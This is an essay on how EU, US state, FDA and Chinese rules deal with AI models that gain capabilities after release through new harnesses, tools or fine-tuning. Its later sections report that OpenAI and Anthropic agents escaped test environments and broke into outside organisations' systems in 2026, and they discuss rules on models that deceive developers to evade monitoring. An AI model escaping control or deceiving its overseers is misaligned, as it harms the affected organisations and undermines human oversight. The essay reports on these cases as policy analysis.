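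California's SB 53, passed in 2025, explicitly counts later training toward a model's total training compute. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training run and any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. If a developer trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and later adds 2×10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1×10^26, which makes the model a "frontier model" under the law. It is less clear who takes on the legal duties if a different company does the last part of the training.

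A developer whose model is above the threshold must publish a transparency report before deploying a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one (quoted in Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law doesn't define "substantially modified" or set a cutoff, such as a fraction of training compute or a change in test scores, so the developer is the first to judge whether its update is large enough to report.

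Suppose a company releases a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between steps, like the one that helped GPT-6 Astra so much in ARC Prize's puzzle games. The weights stay the same. The company could argue that it has changed a product built on the model rather than made a new version of the model. The compute rule supports this argument, since the modifications it names (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) are both kinds of training. But SB 53 aims to prevent catastrophes, and people can cause more harm with a better harness even if the weights don't change. The company's reading seems closer to the text, but until a court or the legislature settles the point, a cautious developer might publish a report anyway.

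Another California law uses broader wording. According to the summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, it requires developers to publish documentation about their training data before they release a generative AI "system or service" or a substantial modification of one. A new harness is part of a system, so it could count as a modification, but the duty is about training data, and a harness has none.

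The legislature may still improve the definitions. California's Department of Technology must review them every year and can recommend changes, according to the National Law Review. The department could propose a list of updates that always make a model count as new, such as adding tools that let an agent run programs on its own.

### How medical regulators approve changes in advance

Medical device regulators have worked on this problem for longer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to approve "locked" algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input and don't learn in use. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an article on the newer approach, describes traditional controls as based on the assumption that a system stays unchanged and is used in its approved form. This fixed-artifact assumption was a poor fit for software that manufacturers wanted to retrain on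 new scans and patient records.

In 2019 the FDA proposed letting manufacturers specify future updates in their original application. It finalised its guidance on these "predetermined change control plans" on December 4, 2024 (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024), and issued a further version in August 2025. By then it had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices, up from fewer than 100 in 2018, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*.

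A plan has three parts, which *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* lists:

- The description of modifications sets out what the manufacturer may change.
- The modification protocol explains how it will make and test each change, and what results the updated device must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks.

If the FDA authorises a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with a device, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new application. A plan is useful only for changes that would otherwise need a new application. Changes outside the plan still need FDA review, according to StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*.

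*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the maker of Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, updated it under such a plan. The maker retrained the system and tested it on patients whose data had not been used in training. The update had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the system identifies) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears). The maker also compared the update with the previous version in subgroups of patients, to confirm that it was no worse for any of them.

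Most manufacturers haven't used these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 devices with plans among the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, where updates are relatively easy to test against a large stock of old scans. Later use may be higher, since the final guidance came out only in December 2024.

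### Why general-purpose models fit such plans badly

The FDA can approve Fibresolve's updates in advance because the system has one job and its maker can measure how well it does it. A general-purpose model has no such defined set of jobs. Its developer could show that the updated model still writes good code and answers medical questions correctly, but those tests would not show whether it had also become better at making weapons.

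The test would also have to detect improvement instead of decline. A medical regulator worries that an update will make a device worse, so the maker has to show that performance hasn't fallen. With dangerous abilities, the worry is that the model has become more capable, often in a skill that nobody was trying to improve.

A plan also binds only the manufacturer. Hospitals don't usually rebuild a diagnostic system, but thousands of companies and hobbyists build harnesses around language models, and the developer can't describe changes in advance that it doesn't know about. And a change plan is an exception to a system of approval before sale. Neither the EU nor the United States has such a system for general-purpose models, so a developer would gain little from having a plan.

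Part of the approach could still work for changes the developer controls. Before release, the developer could test the model with several kinds of harness, up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and a set amount of extra training. It would then publish these limits, along with the highest acceptable score on a test such as a simulated network attack. Changes within the limits could go ahead after a short check, and anything beyond them would require a full assessment.

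*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers a related rule, under which the original developer would have to tell outside modifiers at what point their changes were likely to exceed the "buffers" (roughly, safety margins) in its own safety assessment. That point would be more informative than a threshold of a third of training compute, because it depends on what the developer tested. The paper also considers requiring developers to block fine-tuning above a certain amount of compute, or to revoke the access of customers who break the rules. Neither measure would work once the weights are public.

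### Which changes each rule covers

| Rule | Changed weights | New tools or harness | More inference compute | New uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, original developer | Same model; risk assessment continues | Same model; risk assessment continues | Same model; risk assessment continues | Same model; risk assessment continues |
| EU, outside modifier | New provider, usually above one third of original compute | Not a new model; rules for AI systems may apply | Not covered | Not a new model; rules for AI systems may apply |
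| SB 1047 (vetoed) | New developer at 3×10^25 operations and more than $10 million; otherwise the original developer answers | Original developer answers for the altered copy | No new model | No new model |
| SB 53 | New report if "substantially modified" | Probably no new report | No new report | No new report |
| FDA change plan | Allowed if the plan lists the change and the device passes its tests | The same | The same | New review if outside the plan |

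The EU's rules for original developers give the best protection against gains from tools and inference compute, because they apply without anyone having to decide whether the model is new. How much they protect depends on what continuous assessment requires in practice. Protection is weakest when an outsider builds a harness around a downloaded model and keeps the harness private. The original developer is supposed to keep assessing the model but may never learn of the harness, while the outsider, who knows what the combination can do, has no duty as a model provider to test it.

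## What the EU requires after a model is on the market

The EU treats a model as the same model however often its developer updates it, so the developer's duties while the model is in use matter a great deal. The basic duties for models with systemic risk are in the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, which has applied since August 2, 2025. The provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, which include attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The remaining duty, according to CSET, is to keep the model secure against digital and physical intrusion.

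The duty to assess risks covers risks from a model's use as well as its development, so it continues after release. Under a recital of the EU AI Act (2024), providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", but should assess and reduce risks continuously. Article 55 itself sets no date or event that obliges a provider to test again. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fills that gap for the companies that sign it.

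### A voluntary code for a binding duty

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and others, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Signing is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a provider can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Signing makes this easier because the Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code.

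CSET describes this advantage as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code also complies with the Act. But the Code's first objective states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Regulators could therefore still find a provider in breach of the Act if it completed every step in the Code but missed a dangerous ability.

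The rules on dangerous abilities are in the Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Harnesses and tools are still relevant under this chapter, although it applies to models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". Under recital (b), providers should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, how the surrounding system is built, what other software might include the model, and how much computing power the model will have when it runs.

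The chapter's definition of a model also helps, because one model may have many versions, including "versions with access to different tools". If a provider connects its model to a web browser, Sun and colleagues would say that the system has changed but the model has not. Under the Code, the provider has made another version of the model, and the Code covers that version's risks.

### What the provider prepares before release

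Before release, the provider carries out a full risk assessment. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It describes the results in a Model Report, which it normally sends to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market.

The testing rules in Appendix 3.2 require testers to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods, for instance by adjusting the harness, tools and inference compute or by fine-tuning the model. Their methods must at least match the skills of the likely attackers. They must also match how the provider expects people to use the model, including harnesses that people already use with similar models, if the provider knows about them. So if a provider knows that its customers' harness preserves the model's reasoning, it can't rely on tests in a harness that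 discards it. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is suitable for most tests, about the same as the month that METR's protocol allowed.

For elicitation, the provider has to estimate how much money and time the likely attackers have. The Code specifies this only for outsiders who might steal a model's weights, whom it describes as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

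Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin between the measured risk and the level the provider considers acceptable. The margin has to allow for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", for abilities the testers failed to bring out, and for people getting around the safeguards. The measure doesn't specify a number or a method of calculating one. Since published gains vary widely, any fixed number would have been hard to defend. But a provider can comply with a small margin if it can argue that the margin is "appropriate", and the AI Office has no standard figure to compare it with.

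Measure 7.2 requires the provider to explain why the risks are acceptable, describe its safety margin, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation "would no longer hold". For example, a provider that considers its model safe because it fails at most steps of a simulated network attack might list a public harness that lets the model complete half the steps. Writing this down before release makes it harder for the provider to decide afterwards that such a result doesn't matter. A careless provider could still list conditions so extreme that they would never occur.

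The report must also outline how the provider intends to develop the model over the next six months, so the AI Office should learn about a planned new training method before customers do.

### What happens between full assessments

After release, the provider has to keep checking the model with lighter tests at "trigger points" (Measure 1.2). It may define these by time, training compute, stages of development, user access, inference compute or affordances, which are what a model's surroundings let it do, such as use tools. For example, a provider could run automated tests every month, and again whenever it raises the token limit tenfold or adds a tool. These tests don't have to meet the strict standards for release tests, but a worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment.

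The provider chooses the trigger points but must justify them in its safety framework. This is close to what Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023, except that they also suggested an interval of three months.

Measure 3.5 adds post-market monitoring, which requires the provider to gather information on the model's abilities, tendencies, affordances and effects. The Code lists eleven possible methods, including public leaderboards, bug bounties, and watching software repositories and forums for new patterns of use. The provider must take these methods into account but doesn't have to use any particular one. If it runs its own products on the model, it must also monitor the model inside those products. Anthropic, for example, would have to monitor Claude in Claude Code.

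Providers must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Providers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Each provider decides how many evaluators are "adequate" and publishes its criteria for choosing them.

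Monitoring lasts until the provider stops making the model available. This makes sense for a closed model, which nobody can use after the provider retires it unless someone has stolen the weights, but it fits open-weight models badly because people keep using downloaded copies.

### Five reasons to reopen the report

Measure 7.6 is the most important rule for capability gains after release. It requires a provider to update its Model Report if the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its explanation of why the risks are acceptable. The measure gives five examples of such grounds.

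| Ground for an update | What might cause it |
|---|---|
| A condition that the provider listed in advance has come true | A public harness lets the model complete half of a simulated attack |
| The model's abilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, or will | "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute" |
| The model's use, or the systems people build it into, have changed materially, or will | Power companies start connecting a chat model to their control rooms |
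| A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one | An agent that runs on a closely related model breaks into a company's network |
| New evidence suggests that the earlier assessment was materially wrong | Researchers find an ability that the release tests missed |

These grounds cover gains, such as a new tool, and discoveries, such as a clever prompt. They cover wider access less clearly. The examples don't include a steep fall in price, although elsewhere the Code treats a larger number of users as a source of risk.

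Under Measure 1.2, the grounds for updating the report also require the provider to repeat the full risk assessment, except for parts that are still valid. The provider must finish both the assessment and the updated report before releasing a deliberate change to the model. In every other case, it should finish them "within a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the problem. The provider then sends the AI Office the updated report within five business days of the report's internal approval. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send a shorter interim report and take up to 15 business days for the full one.

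There is also a regular deadline. A provider has to update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, even if nobody has reported a problem. It can skip this update in any of three cases:

- The model's abilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last report.
- The provider will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk the provider has identified.

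The exception for an imminent successor saves the provider from assessing two models at once. But the older model may stay on sale for years after the new one arrives. If it is no longer among the company's most capable models by then, the six-month deadline won't apply to it, even though someone would still have to notice if a new harness made it more dangerous.

### Models that count as "similarly safe"

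Appendix 2 of the Code lets providers avoid repeating the full assessment for every small model. A model can serve as the reference if it has been through that assessment and the AI Office has its report, or if it was on the market before the Code was published on July 10, 2025. In either case, the provider must know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

Another model is similarly safe if its provider foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores at most negligibly higher on quick benchmarks, and it has no known feature that would materially increase the risk. Such a model needs no outside evaluation, and its provider does not have to publish a summary of its report.

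In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Siméon Campos gives the example of a company that releases Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models. If the company shows that Opus is safe and puts similar safeguards on the other two, it has little left to do for them. This is sensible as long as the smaller models remain weaker. But quick benchmarks measure them at one moment in one setting, and a harness can help one model much more than another. The Code asks for a wide safety margin in these comparisons and removes the exemption if the larger model no longer qualifies as the reference model. The provider then has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped, and the smaller model can stay on the market in the meantime.

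### One model over six months

Suppose a provider releases its most capable model, which is closed. The provider considers a 50% success rate on a test of simulated network attacks dangerous. The model scores 30%, and the provider keeps a 10-point margin, so it would treat a score of 40% as an alarm.

In month two, the provider wants to add computer control, which lets the model read a screen, move the mouse and type. The Code lists access to additional tools as an example of a material change. If the provider agrees that this tool undermines its original explanation, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before customers get the tool. If testing takes 20 business days, the provider would have to start about a month before then. If the provider had already planned the tool at release, its first tests should have covered the tool, and it can reuse them.

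The provider may instead conclude that computer control makes no material difference to the risk, and can then launch the tool without updating the report. Its lighter tests might show that this conclusion is wrong, but no outsider has to approve the decision, and the AI Office may not know about it.

In month three, an outsider publishes a harness that raises the model's score. The outsider hasn't trained the model, so it is far from meeting the one-third rule for becoming a provider. The original provider is responsible, but only once it learns of the harness. Suppose it downloads the harness and gets a score of 37%. That is still below the alarm, so the provider can argue that its margin worked as intended. It should still prepare for the next gain, since the Code also requires action if a provider can foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable. At 43%, the provider would have a very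 weak case for doing nothing. It would have to complete a full assessment and update its report within a reasonable time, and might have to restrict access to the model until it had better safeguards.

If the provider hasn't updated its report since release, an update is due in month six. The provider can't rely on the exception for unchanged models, because computer control altered the model's affordances. Unlike the main rule, this exception doesn't depend on whether a change is "material", so a provider that decided in month two that the tool was unimportant still has to account for it in month six.

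If the provider did update its report in month two, the next update seems to be due in month eight. By then, the only new development might be the outsider's harness. The provider could argue that somebody else's software hasn't changed its model, but that reading seems weaker because the Code lists access to tools and computing power among a model's affordances. The Code must also be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks.

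| Time | Event | What is due | What the provider has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The model goes on the market | Full assessment and Model Report | The size of the margin, and what would undo the safety argument |
| Month two | The provider adds computer control | Assessment and updated report before launch, if the tool undermines the safety argument | Whether it does |
| Month three | An outsider publishes a better harness | The same, within a reasonable time after the provider learns of it, if the harness undermines the safety argument | How hard to look, whether the gain is material, and how long is reasonable |
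| Month six | Nothing new | Regular update, if there has been none since release | Whether an exception applies |
| Month eight | Nothing new | Regular update, if the last one was in month two | Whether the outsider's harness changed the model's abilities or affordances |

### Who signed, and what the public can see

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the 21 probably have no model powerful enough for that chapter to apply.

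Meta announced in advance that it wouldn't sign the Code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are all absent from the Commission's list of signatories. All three have published the weights of well-known models, and later gains in capability are hardest to control when the weights are public. Article 55 still applies to any of their models that pose systemic risk and are on the EU market, but the companies haven't promised to follow the Code's timetable.

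The public can see little of how signatories apply Measure 7.6. Signatories need to publish summaries of their Model Reports and updates only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive details. The Commission's page on the Code lists the signatories but no reports or updates, so readers have to look for summaries on each company's website. A missing summary doesn't prove that the company failed to update its report, because the AI Office may have the full version.

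### The Commission's powers and their first use

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The AI Office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

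Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects orders to correct problems to outnumber large fines in the first year and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. The article also says that employees can report violations to the AI Office anonymously, and that companies that build systems on a model can complain to it about the model's provider. The general complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about the duties of model providers. In the example above, a company that built a product on the model could complain that the provider was ignoring the new harness, but an ordinary user couldn't do so through that tool.

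The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that one set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. Another set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. The Commission didn't name the recipients. If a provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. By September the Commission was building secure test environments for these evaluations, where it could run a model in a newly published harness without relying on the provider's own test.

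OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer, were the first companies to come under pressure. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, the Commission sent each company two requests for information and received their answers on November 24. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By then, it had penalised neither company.

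Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Some say it covers only models that are already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market. Article 55 gives the Commission some support because it mentions risks from the development of models, but the Act also contains exemptions for research.

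The dispute is about models that escaped from tests, so its outcome may not settle how the Commission would treat a provider that ignored a new harness. The incidents could still matter for models already on the market, because Measure 7.6 can require an updated report on a released model after a serious incident, even if the incident involved only a similar model.

### Disputes over the rules

Critics can fairly call the grounds for an update vague. Almost every decision in the example depended on words such as "material", "reasonable" or "appropriate". Christoph Winter, director of the Institute for Law & AI, says that many of the Act's most important provisions on general-purpose AI allow more than one reasonable reading.

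Samwald and colleagues write in the Code that AI is developing too rapidly for a narrow, literal reading to remain effective. This is a good reason not to list every tool or token limit that counts as a material change, but it doesn't explain why the Code sets no deadline for assessing a harness that pushes a model past its alarm level. The Code does set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The drafters could also have set a deadline for these assessments, such as 30 business days.

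*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues more broadly that the Act tacitly makes two assumptions that are unreliable for agents: that models and systems have clear boundaries at deployment, and that their risks stay fairly stable afterwards. This criticism is too harsh for the rules on the most capable models, because the Code specifically covers new tools and inference compute. The paper's objections to how the rules work in practice are stronger. It argues that the Act leaves providers too much discretion, and that governments struggle to afford the technical expertise that close supervision would need. In the summer of 2026 the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

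The drafters rely mainly on outside evaluators to guard against lenient self-assessment, but this safeguard has gaps. A provider can proceed without an outside evaluator if it searched early and found nobody qualified, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty. An evaluator who tests the model at release also may not be involved in month three, when the provider decides whether the new harness matters.

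Other critics thought a draft of the Code required too much. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to assessing safety frameworks every six months. It argued that this would divert safety engineers into writing redundant documents, and that providers should update their Model Reports only after "major shifts in a model's risk profile". Under the final Code, framework assessments are due every 12 months, but reports on the most capable models keep the six-month deadline. That deadline is worth the extra work, because a provider that updates its report only after a major shift has to notice the shift first. The exceptions already remove much of the redundant work.

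Confidentiality is harder to judge. The AI Office receives the full reports, with redactions only where national security law requires them, and the drafters let providers remove details from the public versions to protect trade secrets and safeguards. Yet the list of conditions that would undo a provider's safety argument could be very useful to outsiders. For example, if researchers knew that a score of 40% on a test would reopen the assessment, they could warn the provider when they found a harness that let the model reach it. Attackers might also learn what to aim for if the exact test were published. Providers could avoid most of that danger by publishing the kind of test and the score while keeping the tasks secret.

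## What American states and other countries require after release

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable AI models, and all three keep some duties in force after release. None contains anything like Measure 7.6 of the EU's Code, which can require a developer to reassess a released model when a better harness becomes available.

### Three laws with much the same wording

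California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a renegotiated version in March 2026. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as modelled largely on the other two laws.

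All three laws use the same definitions for the companies they cover. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A company that only builds harnesses around other companies' models is not a frontier developer, even if the combination of harness and model is dangerous.

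New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how much outsiders took part in them. It must separately publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for dangerous abilities and what it does when it finds them.

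"Catastrophic" means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The model must have contributed materially, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Harm from a model combined with other software also counts, unless the model's own contribution was immaterial. A developer that assesses only the model by itself at release therefore omits part of the risk the law defines.

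The laws differ mainly in their deadlines and in Illinois's audit requirement. The Illinois entries below follow the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as the Illinois Senate passed it, but their starting dates come from law firms' summaries of the final law.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit a year later |
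| At release | Transparency report; large developers add risk summaries | The same | The same, with machine-readable summaries |
| Every year (large developers) | Review of the framework | Review of the framework | Review of the framework and an independent audit |
| Every three months, unless another schedule applies (large developers) | Summary of risks from the company's own use of its models | The same | The same |
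| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be at least 3%. For the largest developers, a fine under the state laws would be too small to affect a business decision, but a public lawsuit by a state's attorney general might affect one.

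New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a "disclosure statement" with the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and to renew it whenever that information changes materially. A company has to renew the statement if an investor buys a large stake, but the requirement doesn't cover changes in what its model can do, such as a new ability to break into networks.

### Reporting harm, reviewing a policy and reassessing a model

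A law can require a company to report harm, review its safety policy, or reassess a released model when the model's capabilities grow. The state laws impose the first two duties but can easily be misread as imposing the third.

**Incident reports.** New York and Illinois define four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury caused by someone tampering with or stealing a model's weights, death or injury caused by the developer losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if no one is hurt. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives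 much the same list for SB 53.

A harness that doubles a model's success at hacking fits none of these descriptions until someone uses it to cause enormous damage. The public can also report critical incidents to the New York and Illinois authorities, but a researcher who has only found a dangerous new ability has no incident to report.

The deadlines begin when the developer learns enough to believe that an incident has happened or, in California, when it discovers one. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* points out that SB 53 doesn't define "discover" and advises companies to define it themselves. None of the incident rules specifies how hard a developer must look for incidents.

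The yearly review covers the framework, a document about how the company manages risk in general. A developer could correct a few outdated passages and publish the result without testing a model it released the year before.

Illinois's audit goes further because an outside auditor checks the company's work. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay can't depend on the result. It sees the unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor examines the company's compliance and internal controls but doesn't have to test the model.

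The laws require new risk summaries when a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a model. This rule doesn't apply when an outsider publishes a harness, because the developer hasn't released anything.

The quarterly summaries come closer to regular reassessment, but they cover risks from the company's *internal* use of its models. The laws cover internal use because a model can do damage inside a company before any customer sees it. Oddly, though, a state may receive a summary four times a year of the risks from a model's use inside its developer, but nothing more after release about the risks from its use by millions of customers. Even for internal use, the laws require only a summary of "any assessment", so a company that made no assessment might conclude that it has nothing to send.

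| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Review the company's policy | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly, plus an outside audit | Yearly |
| Reassess a released model because it can now do more | No general duty | No general duty | No general duty | Yes, if the change materially undermines the safety argument |

A developer can still commit itself to retesting models after release. Its framework must describe what triggers an update and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. All three laws also let the attorney general seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework. If a large developer promises in its framework to retest all its models on sale every six months, the promise is enforceable, and in Illinois an auditor will check each year whether the company kept it.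 But a company can avoid the risk of a penalty by promising less.

In the earlier example, a provider's model scores 30% on a test of network attacks at release and 43% three months later in somebody else's harness. The EU's Code would require the provider to complete a new assessment. The state laws would not require a new report, unless the provider's own framework does, because the provider has released no modified version and nobody has been hurt. At its next yearly review, the provider could update the framework without mentioning the harness.

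The company would have to be careful about what it said in public, because the laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable at the time. The original report was true when the company published it, but repeating its conclusion to a journalist after seeing the 43% would be much harder to defend. California and Illinois also forbid retaliation against employees who assess such risks and report a danger of catastrophe to the authorities. In those two states, their reports may be the most likely way for officials to learn of a gain that a developer has chosen to ignore. New York's RAISE Act has no such protection.

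### SB 53's first year

The California law's supporters mostly defend it as a way to collect evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state published in June 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would design and disclose their own safety practices, and the government would check their claims.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) examine how to put SB 53 into practice a year after it passed. They say that risks that were hypothetical in 2025 are now documented, as models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases. They call SB 53 a critical first step but leave open which companies it should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. These questions are rather basic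 for a law that had been in force for ten months. The writers have inside knowledge of the subject, and some have since joined organisations with a stake in it, including one who moved to the state office that receives the incident reports and another who moved to Anthropic.

In early 2026, California's Office of Emergency Services still had no official reporting system and gave companies interim contact details, according to Mondaq's article. The law keeps reports confidential, so the public can't see how many the office has received. Its first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027, so any assessment of the law's first year relies mainly on incidents that became public in other ways.

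The best-known incidents are the break-ins of the summer of 2026, which made headlines around the world. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models entered the systems of three outside organisations. Nobody is reported to have died or been injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so the only category in SB 53 that might apply is the one for models that deceive their developers. An agent that escapes a test environment might fall under it, but lawyers could argue about whether the agent deceived anyone and whether the test was designed to provoke that behaviour. A company could plausibly have concluded that SB 53 didn't require it to report these attacks.

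Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, to catch conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information. This would fill the gap that the break-ins exposed, but it wouldn't help with a harness that someone builds after release, because the proposal concerns the period before release.

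Singer and colleagues also want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models. The first year has therefore produced a good argument for defining incidents more broadly, but almost no public evidence about how released models gained abilities. This is unsurprising, because the law doesn't require companies to collect such evidence.

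### Federal attempts to override the states

Opponents of state AI laws have tried to block them at the federal level. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. The order did not itself repeal any state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

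In November 2026, Singer and colleagues described the federal government as still grappling with how to regulate these models. States have been legislating in place of Congress. Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws set a de facto national standard because developers will offer their models in all three states. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), describe an "emerging patchwork". For the duties relevant here, "national standard" is the closer description, because whole paragraphs of the New York and Illinois laws are the same.

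The newer laws also include provisions for a future federal law. New York can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, as long as they send the state a copy. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal scheme in place of its whole law, but only if that scheme also requires independent audits. A federal rule without audits could therefore replace some of New York's reporting procedure, but it wouldn't replace Illinois's law unless Congress expressly overrode it.

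### China's filing rules

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China, regardless of how much computation is behind the model. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as most public chatbots could, the company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which in practice it does before launch. The Measures don't cover companies that only use a model internally, whereas the American states ask about internal use every three months.

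Several rules determine whether a company must file again after changing its model. The 2022 algorithm rules, which the Interim Measures refer to, give a company ten working days to update its filing if the filed information changes. Rules from 2018 on services that can influence opinion require a new security assessment when new technology, a new function or growth in users greatly increases that influence. Technical guidance from 2024 adds that companies should repeat their own assessment after important model updates.

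China has a form of the duty that the American states lack. Its rule on user numbers also covers wider access more directly than the EU's examples do. None of these rules gives a figure for how large a change must be. A company that builds an app on a model someone else has filed can usually register through a simpler process, so a new harness may receive less scrutiny than a new model.

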